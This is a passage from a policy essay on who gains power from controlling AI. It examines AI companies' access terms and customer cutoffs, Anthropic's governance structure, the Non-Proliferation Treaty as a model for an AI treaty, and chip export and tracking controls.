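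The company's interests mostly match the public's on weapons and terrorism, because a company whose model helped someone commit mass murder would suffer badly for it. But the same contracts also protect the company from competition. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google tells customers not to use its services to "develop models that compete with the Services". Anthropic bars customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".

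Anthropic's ban is the widest because it covers products that compete with Claude, even if their makers don't train models. For example, Anthropic sells a coding assistant, Claude Code, and many other companies sell coding assistants that run on Claude. Anthropic can approve exceptions, so in practice the ban lets it choose which competitors to tolerate.

Part of this can be defended on safety grounds, because training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, can copy the original's abilities without its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But the ban also applies to competitors with better safeguards than Anthropic's, so its main purpose is probably commercial.

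Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share filing as saying that its core plan is for AI to help build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. On this reading, Anthropic denies its customers the use of Claude that it considers most important to its own survival. Like a self-interested enforcer, it does what it forbids others to do, but it also built Claude, and the law seldom requires a company to help its competitors.

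Customers who lose access have few ways to fight back. Anthropic can end a business contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and can suspend a customer sooner if it reasonably believes the customer has broken certain rules. The two sides must try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before either can take it to a single arbitrator. Even a customer who wins might recover little, because damages generally exclude lost profits and can't exceed the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A startup that paid $1 million for Claude that year and lost $20 million in sales could recover at most $1 million.

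People who use ChatGPT can appeal a suspension to OpenAI's own support team, and if that fails, they usually have to go to arbitration. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers gave them somewhat more security than Anthropic does. OpenAI generally couldn't end a contract early unless the customer seriously breached it and didn't fix the problem within 30 days, although it could suspend service without warning if necessary.

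An AI company can change its terms without anyone's approval, whereas AT&T had to file its ban on outside equipment with the Federal Communications Commission, where the maker of the Hush-A-Phone could challenge it.

### Four decisions about access

A clear case of a company putting its own interests first came in June 2025. Windsurf, a startup that made a coding assistant, depended heavily on Anthropic's Claude. After reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. According to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Windsurf had less than five days' notice and warned that such conduct would harm many others in the industry.

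Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the company's decision to cut Windsurf's access to Claude by saying it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that he also said computing capacity was short and that he wanted to save it for "lasting partnerships". The shortage may have been real, but neither reason concerns protecting the public. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) points out that nobody had confirmed the sale and that Windsurf was still independent as far as outsiders knew.

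The sale then fell through. Another startup, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude. Windsurf had survived the loss of access partly because it had alternatives. Particle.news' *Anthropic Cuts Windsurf's Claude Access Following OpenAI Acquisition Reports* notes that Windsurf offered Google's Gemini at a reduced rate and that users could connect their own Anthropic accounts.

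Anthropic's limits on outside coding tools are harder to judge. Some programmers paid up to $200 a month for a Claude subscription and used it through OpenCode, an open-source rival to Claude Code. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026, and in April it stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents. It said outside tools produced unusual traffic and faults that were hard to diagnose, and that it had not designed subscriptions for such heavy use. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had recently joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source.

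Both accounts could be true. Heavy users paid far less with a subscription than they would have at Anthropic's pay-as-you-go prices, so Anthropic had reason to end the discount. But it kept the discount for people who used its own tool. OpenCode users could still run Claude there at full price, or switch to OpenAI, which let its subscribers use outside tools.

Safety is a much more plausible reason for Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers. Anthropic already refused to serve people in China. In September 2025, it extended the ban to any company, wherever it operated, that was more than half owned by companies based in China or another country it didn't serve. It argued that the Chinese government could force such companies to share data or help its military, and that they could use Claude to train competing models.

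The ban applies to customers based on their ownership rather than their conduct, so it excludes a harmless games studio in Singapore along with a military supplier. An appeal would not help the studio unless it found a new owner. The ban also hinders Chinese AI developers, who compete with Anthropic. But an Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when its annualized revenue was about $5 billion. The ban also sent customers to competitors, and the Chinese developer Zhipu quickly offered to help Claude users move to its models. A company seeking only profit would probably have banned the AI developers and kept the games studio.

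Anthropic's decision to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, had the strongest safety case. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to 11 large organisations and about 40 smaller or less prominent ones that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Selling the model to everyone would have brought in more money, at least at first.

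Choosing the users still gave Anthropic a great deal of power over other companies' markets. The 11 included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which could test software with a tool that smaller security companies couldn't buy. They also included Amazon and Google, which are among Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic would have had good reason to choose those two even if they hadn't invested, because they run much of the world's computing. But an excluded company had no published standard to meet and nobody independent to appeal to.

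A week later, OpenAI instead offered a version of its model for cyber defence to thousands of people who could prove their identity, and argued that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI was competing for the same customers, so it had a commercial reason to argue this. Its approach is fairer to small companies, since they can apply without already being important, but a larger group of users is more likely to include an attacker. A short list could be right for a sufficiently dangerous model, but the company could still publish its criteria and let outsiders review its refusals.

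### What changed Apple's App Store

Apple has policed other companies' software for much longer, since it opened its App Store in 2008. It reviews every app before release and has usually taken up to 30% of what customers pay for digital goods. Most iPhone owners couldn't install apps from anywhere else. Apple argues that this protects them from fraud and malicious software, and to some extent it does.

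In 2018, Apple added its own tool for limiting phone use. The following year, the *New York Times* found that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most popular apps for limiting screen time or supervising children. Apple replied that several of these apps used technology meant for managing employees' phones, which gave the apps' makers too much access to children's data. Two months later, Apple allowed the technology again under strict privacy conditions. The privacy risk was real, but a much narrower rule was enough to deal with it, as with the telephone.

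Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple in a US court in 2020 after Apple removed the game from the App Store for taking payments directly. A judge rejected most of Epic's claims in 2021 but ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. When the order took effect in 2024, Apple began charging up to 27% on those outside purchases. This was three percentage points less than its usual commission, a saving that card fees could easily use up. In April 2025, the judge found that Apple had wilfully violated the order and banned the charge entirely. An appeals court upheld the finding that December but said Apple should be able to charge something.

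The EU's Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on a few very large technology companies, went further. Since March 2024, it has required Apple to allow competing app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apple can still check those stores' apps for malicious software, but it no longer decides alone which apps people can have. Apple responded with new fees and kept some features out of the EU, saying the law made those features unsafe to offer. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers told customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

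A similar law for AI could let companies cut off customers for misuse but not for competing with them. Someone would then have to judge the company's real reason, and the company could usually cite some breach of its rules. The Digital Markets Act, as adopted in 2022, covers virtual assistants and cloud computing but doesn't list AI models as a separate service.

AI customers also have less need of such a law than app makers did. An app maker that left Apple could no longer reach iPhone users, whereas Windsurf could offer its users Gemini within days. This is a good reason to delay the full set of duties, as long as several companies continue to offer models of similar quality.

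### Where customers can go instead

Competition protects ordinary customers fairly well, but it does much less for anyone who wants to build a competing model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all forbid customers from using their services to do that, so switching between them doesn't help.

Open-weight models help because nobody can cut off a company that runs one on its own computers. Some licences also allow what the closed providers forbid. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it let anyone use the model's output to train other models. But open-weight models also protect people whom an honest company would rightly cut off, such as criminals planning cyberattacks.

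Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the spread of Chinese models among American companies. According to the news site The Record, the report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and says companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Cursor competes with Claude Code, so its maker has another reason to want a model that a competitor can't switch off.

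The two chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. A ban limited to those areas would leave most companies free to use Chinese models. A general ban would make American companies much more dependent on a few closed providers unless good American open models already existed, so the order in which Congress acted on the two recommendations would matter.

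Large customers can also negotiate better contracts, although the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows that a customer as powerful as the US government may retaliate instead. Competition law offers smaller customers some protection, but it is limited in the United States. Even a monopolist there can usually refuse to deal with a competitor, and none of the leading AI developers is clearly a monopolist. European authorities have moved faster. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept competing AI chatbots off WhatsApp. But Meta's power came from WhatsApp's huge user base, so the decision may not help a customer that an AI developer has cut off from its model.

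### Who controls Anthropic

A company's owners and directors could also stop it from abusing its power over customers. Anthropic has an unusual structure meant to keep investors from putting profit first, which it described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, explain its five classes of stock:

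| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of the vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |
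| E | Employees | A vote on certain protections |

Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote, according to the filing, as quoted by Lichtenberg. Selling more shares can't dilute the founders' majority, which ends only if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

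Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic's charitable fund holds 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. Together, the seven founders own about 10% of the company but control most of the vote. Anthropic (2026) expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78, so each founder's stake would be worth about $18 billion at the middle of that range. Barmann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* that the company planned to go public on 19 November despite a bad market for AI companies.

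Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. This weakens their financial reason to treat customers or competitors badly, although the remaining $3.6 billion each would still be a large incentive. The pledge doesn't reduce their control, since they could give away 98% and keep the deciding vote. They may also care more about Anthropic's influence than about money, much as Wilson thought officials cared more about autonomy than about budgets.

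The trust is supposed to be the independent check. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. The trustees choose most of the directors, but according to Popular AI, the filing expressly denies them authority over strategy or daily management, so they would not decide whether to cut off another company like Windsurf.

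Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trust still has some power, because directors it chose could dismiss a reckless chief executive. But if the founders themselves abused their position, the trust might not be able to stop them for long.

This is entrenchment by Levinson and Sachs's definition, because the founders have made themselves very hard to remove. It could be useful if impatient shareholders wanted Anthropic to release a dangerous model. It doesn't protect against the founders' mistakes or decisions that benefit the founders and shareholders but harm a customer.

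Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its actions affect. Those people include customers and competitors, but Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the duty. Once Anthropic is listed on a stock exchange, a customer would need to own about $2 million of Anthropic's shares, alone or with others, to bring such a suit.

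## What does the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty show about rules that favour those who came first?

Anthropic's founders wrote their control into the company's shares before offering any to the public. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did something similar in the 1960s. They already had nuclear weapons, and they helped write the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which lets them keep those weapons for now and forbids nearly every other state to get any. The treaty took effect in 1970, and all but five of the world's states belong to it (Gibbons 2021).

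### Two tiers with different duties

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

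| Articles | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to get them | Must not build or accept nuclear weapons, or seek help in building them |
| III | No duty to accept inspection | Must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear activities |
| IV | May use nuclear energy peacefully, and must help others to do so if they can | The same |
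| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The same |

The drafters wrote some of these duties much more precisely than others. A state that joins today must start negotiating its inspection agreement by the day it joins, and the agreement must take effect within 18 months. The promise to disarm has no such timetable. Under Article VI, states commit to negotiations on ending the arms race "at an early date", and nobody inspects the result.

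Setting the cut-off 18 months before the treaty opened for signature had the advantage that no state could hurry to test a bomb and qualify. But a state that tested later can never qualify, however responsibly it behaves. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did in 1991.

### Why the top tier stays the same

An amendment to the treaty needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the IAEA's board. Any one of the five can therefore block an amendment that would recognise a sixth nuclear-weapon state or set a deadline for disarmament. Non-nuclear members have the same veto while they sit on the board.

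The other members originally had one strong source of leverage, because the treaty was due to run for 25 years, after which a majority would decide how long to extend it. At a conference in 1990, Mexico led a group of states that wanted progress towards a ban on nuclear tests before they would agree to an extension. The United States, Britain and Russia wanted the treaty to be permanent. American diplomats approached decision-makers in every member state, flew delegates from Pacific islands to New York and paid for their hotels. On 11 May 1995, the members made the treaty permanent without conditions.

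How freely they chose is disputed. One reviewer in H-Diplo/RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-35* (2024) thought Gibbons's book played down American coercion, especially in 1995. Either way, the non-nuclear states gave up their only scheduled chance to refuse. They still meet the five nuclear-weapon states every few years to review the treaty, and often complain about the lack of disarmament, but the treaty has no procedure for settling disputes.

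A member can also leave the treaty, but it must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The five nuclear-weapon states are the Council's permanent members, each with a veto. Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer have studied withdrawal as a way to press the five to disarm, but a small state acting alone would probably lose more than it gained. A permanent ban on spreading nuclear weapons may well be worth entrenching, but the 1995 vote also entrenched the privileges of the five.

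### Bargain, collusion or injustice?

Officially, the treaty is a bargain. According to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, the nuclear powers agree to work towards disarmament and help others get peaceful nuclear technology, and in exchange the others agree never to seek the bomb. Supporters can point out that, as Gibbons notes, Ireland and other states had been asking for such an agreement since the 1950s, before the superpowers decided that it suited them. A country without nuclear weapons may be much safer if its neighbours have none either, so it can have good reason to sign even a very unequal treaty.

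Others see the treaty as a cartel in which the leading powers agreed to keep competitors out. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used game theory to combine the two accounts. They argue that most states complied willingly, that the superpowers colluded to coerce the rest, and that the willing compliance and the coercion depended on each other.

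An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 20 states could build a bomb, and that each superpower would lose 4 for every state that did. Forcing one state to stop takes 10, or 5 from each superpower if they share the burden equally. If all 20 want the bomb whatever happens, each superpower would have to spend 100 to avoid a loss of 80, so neither tries. But if 18 of them want the bomb only if another of the 20 gets it, the superpowers have to stop just the other two. Each then spends 10 to avoid the same loss of 80.

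One superpower had the means to police the spread of nuclear weapons alone. But Coe and Vaynman argue that each needed the other's cooperation to avoid exploitation, because if it pressed its own allies to give up the bomb, its rival might otherwise benefit from the quarrel. They argue that the superpowers colluded because newly nuclear allies had caused trouble, with France defying the United States inside NATO and China falling out with Moscow. Their evidence includes records of the treaty negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

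The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this explanation of the timing. In his review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), he points out that in the late 1950s the United States was still sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, sometimes with dangerously little control over them. He thinks it changed course because the Soviet Union had become able to strike American territory, which made reducing the risk of war urgent. He thinks the Soviets worried mainly about West Germany, not China. If so, the two evenly matched rivals tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as part of a wider effort to stabilise their relationship.

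Under both explanations the policers serve themselves, and they enforced the rules selectively, as one would expect. The United States objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme until it needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, then said that Washington would "set that aside for the time being". *Competition, Collusion, and Inclusion* (Bustamante, 2024) argues more generally that members of elite international clubs keep outsiders out when they collude and help some of them in when they compete. In the 2000s, the United States sought a civil nuclear agreement with India, which had kept its bombs and stayed out of the treaty. That fits the argument if Washington wanted a partner against China.

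Critics have called the treaty unjust from the start. Argentina's diplomats described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed", and the Indian politician Jaswant Singh later called the system "nuclear apartheid". The same complaint helped produce a separate 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members. The historian Jayita Sarkar, writing for the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, asked why Chinese and Indian tests had alarmed American officials about a chain reaction of new nuclear states when British and French tests had not. Britain and France were American allies, which may be an innocent explanation, but France was a difficult ally and India was not an enemy.

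The treaty also promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, but suppliers later restricted it. After India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, seven supplier states began to coordinate limits on their nuclear exports. The limits made it harder to build a bomb, but many states outside the group resented them because they had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for access to the technology and had no say in the new rules.

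The Non-Proliferation Treaty may be unjust even if it was worth signing, because it could make every member safer and still give five of them far more than their fair share of the benefits.

### Did it slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

The simplest evidence is encouraging. Only North Korea has left the treaty, and no state has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Iraq tried, and did some of its secret work next to buildings that inspectors were visiting. The inspectors learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider inspection powers in many countries.

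Statistical studies disagree about whether the treaty reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that only six of the 13 studies Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected linked the treaty to less proliferation. The main difficulty in measuring its effect is that states with no interest in the bomb are the most likely to sign, so members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty did nothing. In their own 2016 study, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by accounting for how inclined each state was to join treaties, and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

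They suggest two reasons. The treaty gives states better information about one another, which gives them more to lose by cheating, and domestic politics helps hold governments to their promises. Neither reason is entirely convincing, because states usually develop nuclear weapons in secret, and few voters or businesses have a stake in making their government comply.

Comparing members with non-members could also miss much of the treaty's effect. If the treaty stops a country's rival from building a bomb, the country has less reason to build one, whether or not it has signed. The comparison would show no effect, since both members and non-members held back. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, most of the benefit comes from this kind of reassurance, and they conclude that the regime has reduced proliferation substantially.

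They are probably right, but part of the credit belongs to the United States, which also offered its allies protection, threatened to withdraw it, and restricted exports. Without a superpower behind it, the same treaty might have achieved very little.

### Did the nuclear powers keep their promise?

The United States and Russia have dismantled much of their Cold War arsenals, but all five nuclear-weapon states still have the bomb more than 50 years after the treaty took effect. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, says that China and Russia are expanding their nuclear arsenals and that the United States plans nearly $2 trillion in nuclear spending. It warns that a three-way arms race would tempt many states that have not built nuclear weapons to do so.

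Article VI requires negotiation, so a new missile does not by itself break it. A government could negotiate in good faith for decades while building weapons in case the talks fail. But because the article is weak, we would also expect governments to keep building. The non-nuclear states gave up something inspectors could check in return for a promise about the five nuclear states' intentions, which nobody could check. After 1995, the non-nuclear states also could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

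### Who would be in the top tier of an AI treaty?

American and British internationalists once campaigned to put dangerous technology, first aviation and then atomic energy, under an authority that belonged to no country. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, recounts Waqar Zaidi's history of these campaigns, both of which failed. Many early plans for a world security force had assumed that particular countries' armed services would do the work under an international flag, and the planners tended to have their own country's forces in mind.

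*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorts them into seven types, from scientific panels to agencies that would enforce restrictions. The IAEA is a common model for the enforcement agencies. It also promotes peaceful nuclear energy, and the review raises the question of whether an AI body might need a similar dual mandate. An agency that both spread AI and policed it would have a reason to overlook problems with it.

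Copying the NPT's division of duties would create a worse problem. The treaty requires inspections in states that don't have the bomb, because its purpose is to stop the bomb from spreading. A similar AI treaty could help keep dangerous models from spreading to more states. But the companies most likely to lose control of an AI system are those training the most advanced models, and they would be in the states exempt from inspection, which would almost certainly include the United States and China.

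A treaty that capped training would set the same limit for everyone, but whether that made it fairer would depend on where the limit was. If the leading state has trained a model with 100 units of compute and its nearest follower has used 20, a cap of 100 would let the follower catch up. A cap of 50 would stop the follower at half the leader's level, while the leader would keep its existing model unless the treaty banned its use. The lower cap would do more to slow dangerous development, but it would also do more to protect the leader, much as the 1967 cut-off protected the states that already had nuclear weapons.

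Negotiators could reduce this conflict by making the leader share its model or accept the strictest inspections. They could also let states join the top tier by meeting a published safety standard, instead of limiting it to those that qualified by a set date. States might then race to meet the standard, but that would be less worrying than a race to explode a bomb.

The rules for leaving might be the harder part of an AI treaty to design. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A state that left an AI treaty would keep its chips, its researchers and any models that others had shared with it. The NPT's three-month notice period is about as long as the wait Amodei wants between finishing a model and using it to develop the next one, so the same period in an AI treaty might give other states little time to respond.

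### Clubs that anyone can join later

An agreement can favour its founders without formal tiers. The UN's AI Advisory Body looked at some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*, found that the seven wealthy democracies of the G7 took part in all of them, while more than 100 other states took part in none.

The first binding treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, although the United States was only an observer. China was absent. The Commission deliberately slowed the talks until it had a mandate from EU governments,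 and negotiated knowing that EU members could satisfy the treaty by obeying the EU's AI Act. American officials wanted the treaty to cover only governments' use of AI.

The final text exempts most private-sector activity and national-security uses. Hoxtell expects these exemptions to limit the treaty's effect, but notes that the flexible wording makes it easier for more states to join. A country that joins now accepts rules that others shaped to fit their own laws. That is a much smaller disadvantage than permanent second-class status, though the treaty restrains much less than the NPT does.

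Britain wants to try a broader club. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
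- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal doesn't yet say how states would join or leave, or what would happen if one broke the rules. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss, and it has offered its expertise to other governments. This would give Britain more influence than its share of the world's AI development would suggest. The institute has experience testing advanced models, so the offer is reasonable, but other states would be wise to ask for the right to revise the standards later.

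*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which is an advantage over a club of democracies. But their membership also means that the two states with the most to lose from strict rules would have the most power to weaken them.

### Does spreading AI spread power?

The UN has instead addressed inequality by trying to get AI to more countries. In a preliminary report published in July 2026, its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that a few companies in a few countries control the computing power, data and talent that AI depends on. The panel proposed a Global AI Fund to help others catch up.

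McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects that the fund could strengthen the companies it is supposed to counterbalance. If those companies contributed computing power, models and training, recipient countries would come to depend on them. Even a locally owned data centre may run on Nvidia chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil adds that earlier UN advisers warned about concentration in 2023, but governments left most of their concerns out of the agreement they adopted the following year.

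The panel recognised part of this danger, noting that countries relying on foreign models can gain access to AI while losing practical control over it. Access is still valuable to countries that depend on others for it. Hundreds of millions of people have no reliable electricity, and many governments in poorer countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse. McNeil identifies a risk in the fund's design but does not show that these countries would be better off without the fund.

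But the nuclear suppliers' behaviour after 1974 supports McNeil's concern. They tightened their terms for a good reason, and the states that had relied on their promises could do little about it. If a fund paid for computers that a country owned, and for open-weight models that nobody could withdraw, the country would be less exposed to such changes. But those models would be harder to control if one turned out to be dangerous.

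### Could anyone enforce two tiers of AI?

Several features of nuclear technology made it possible to hold most states in the lower tier. AI shares some of them.

| Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|
| A bomb needs scarce material that inspectors can measure and track | Training needs large numbers of advanced chips, but anyone who gets hold of a finished model can copy it |
| A few states supplied most of the technology | A few companies make the best chips |
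| A test explosion shows that a state has the bomb | Abilities grow by degrees, and a developer can keep a model secret |
| Inspectors can usually tell a power station from a weapons programme | One model can help with both medicine and cyberattacks |
| Governments own the weapons | Private companies train most of the leading models |

Monitoring chips is the most promising way to enforce an AI treaty, and it would give a great deal of power to whoever did it. The NPT's safeguards are likewise meant to monitor the flow of nuclear material at "certain strategic points". But each additional bomb requires more of that material, whereas a stolen AI model can run on many machines at once. An AI treaty would therefore have to protect trained models from theft as well as monitor the places where they are trained.

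The NPT also needed two superpowers willing to enforce it together. Coe and Vaynman's account suggests that the United States and China might cooperate once advanced AI in other countries, including their allies, began to cause them serious trouble. Nuti argues that the superpowers cooperated because each had become vulnerable to the other and neither could expect to escape that. If he is right, the United States and China are unlikely to police anyone else's AI together while either still believes it can win the race.

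## Who gains power from the systems built to control AI chips?

The United States already restricts other countries' access to the chips that train advanced AI, and it doesn't need a treaty to do so. Enforcing a limit on AI training would probably start with the same chips and use much the same methods. The US government has the most practice with these methods, but the leading AI developers are also based in the United States.

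### Why chips are a good place to start

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for focusing on compute. A large training project is easy to detect because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Chips are also excludable, meaning a seller can refuse to supply them, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to withhold. Officials can count chips and add up their speeds. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps in making them.

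Nvidia designs its H200 chip in California, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, using extreme ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, which gives buyers more choice, but TSMC makes those too. A government with influence over TSMC or ASML can therefore affect nearly every leading developer.

Sastry and colleagues argue that control over compute lets governments see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when, and by whom. A public-spirited policer needs that influence to stop a dangerous project, but the same influence is just as useful to a policer that wants its own companies to win.

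### Who would hold the switch

| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Who controls it | What they learn | What else they could use it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Law | The US Commerce Department, under the president | Who is buying chips, and how many | Trade bargaining, raising money |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Law for some customers with Chinese parent companies; wider checks are proposals | Cloud companies, under government rules | Who rents computing power, and how much | Watching competitors |
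| Chip registry | Proposal | Whoever keeps the register | Who owns each chip, and where it should be | Taxing or seizing chips |
| Location verification | Optional software exists; a pending bill could make it compulsory | The chipmaker or a government | Roughly where a chip is running | Finding a rival's data centres |
| Limits or off-switches in the hardware | Proposals for AI chips | Whoever holds the digital keys | Little or a lot, depending on the design | Disabling a rival's chips in a dispute |

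An export licence is permission to ship specific chips to a specific buyer. American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government can restrict what TSMC makes in Taiwan.

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them in another country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November for chips they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of speed, added up across linked data centres. An H200 scores about 15,800, so it would take roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold.

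To comply, cloud companies have to find out who ultimately owns their customers and how much computing power each one uses. Several of the biggest cloud companies also develop AI, and they could learn from these records when a competitor was preparing a large training project.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials think buyers are more likely to pass them on. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. The exemption has a security rationale, since Washington can punish American companies more easily, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage.

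A chip registry would record each chip's serial number and owner, and inspectors could check whether a sample of the chips were at their registered locations. This would make smuggling harder to hide. It would also produce a list of every large data centre, which thieves and foreign militaries would want.

Location verification would make some of those inspections unnecessary. A trusted server sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. The exchange reveals that the chip is running and roughly where it is, but not what it is computing.

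In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software to estimate its chips' locations. The following March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory tracking "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could track its chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. If Foster is right, the industry made tracking sound less feasible to Congress than its own engineers believed it was. The FCC had a similar problem when it depended on the telephone companies for information about the telephone network.

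The most powerful tools would act on the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), from the think tank RAND, describes two. In one, a chip needs a new digital licence every so often and stops working properly without it. In the other, chips can exchange data quickly only within a fixed group, making it hard to combine thousands of them for a large training project. Nvidia says its chips contain no off-switches, but Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

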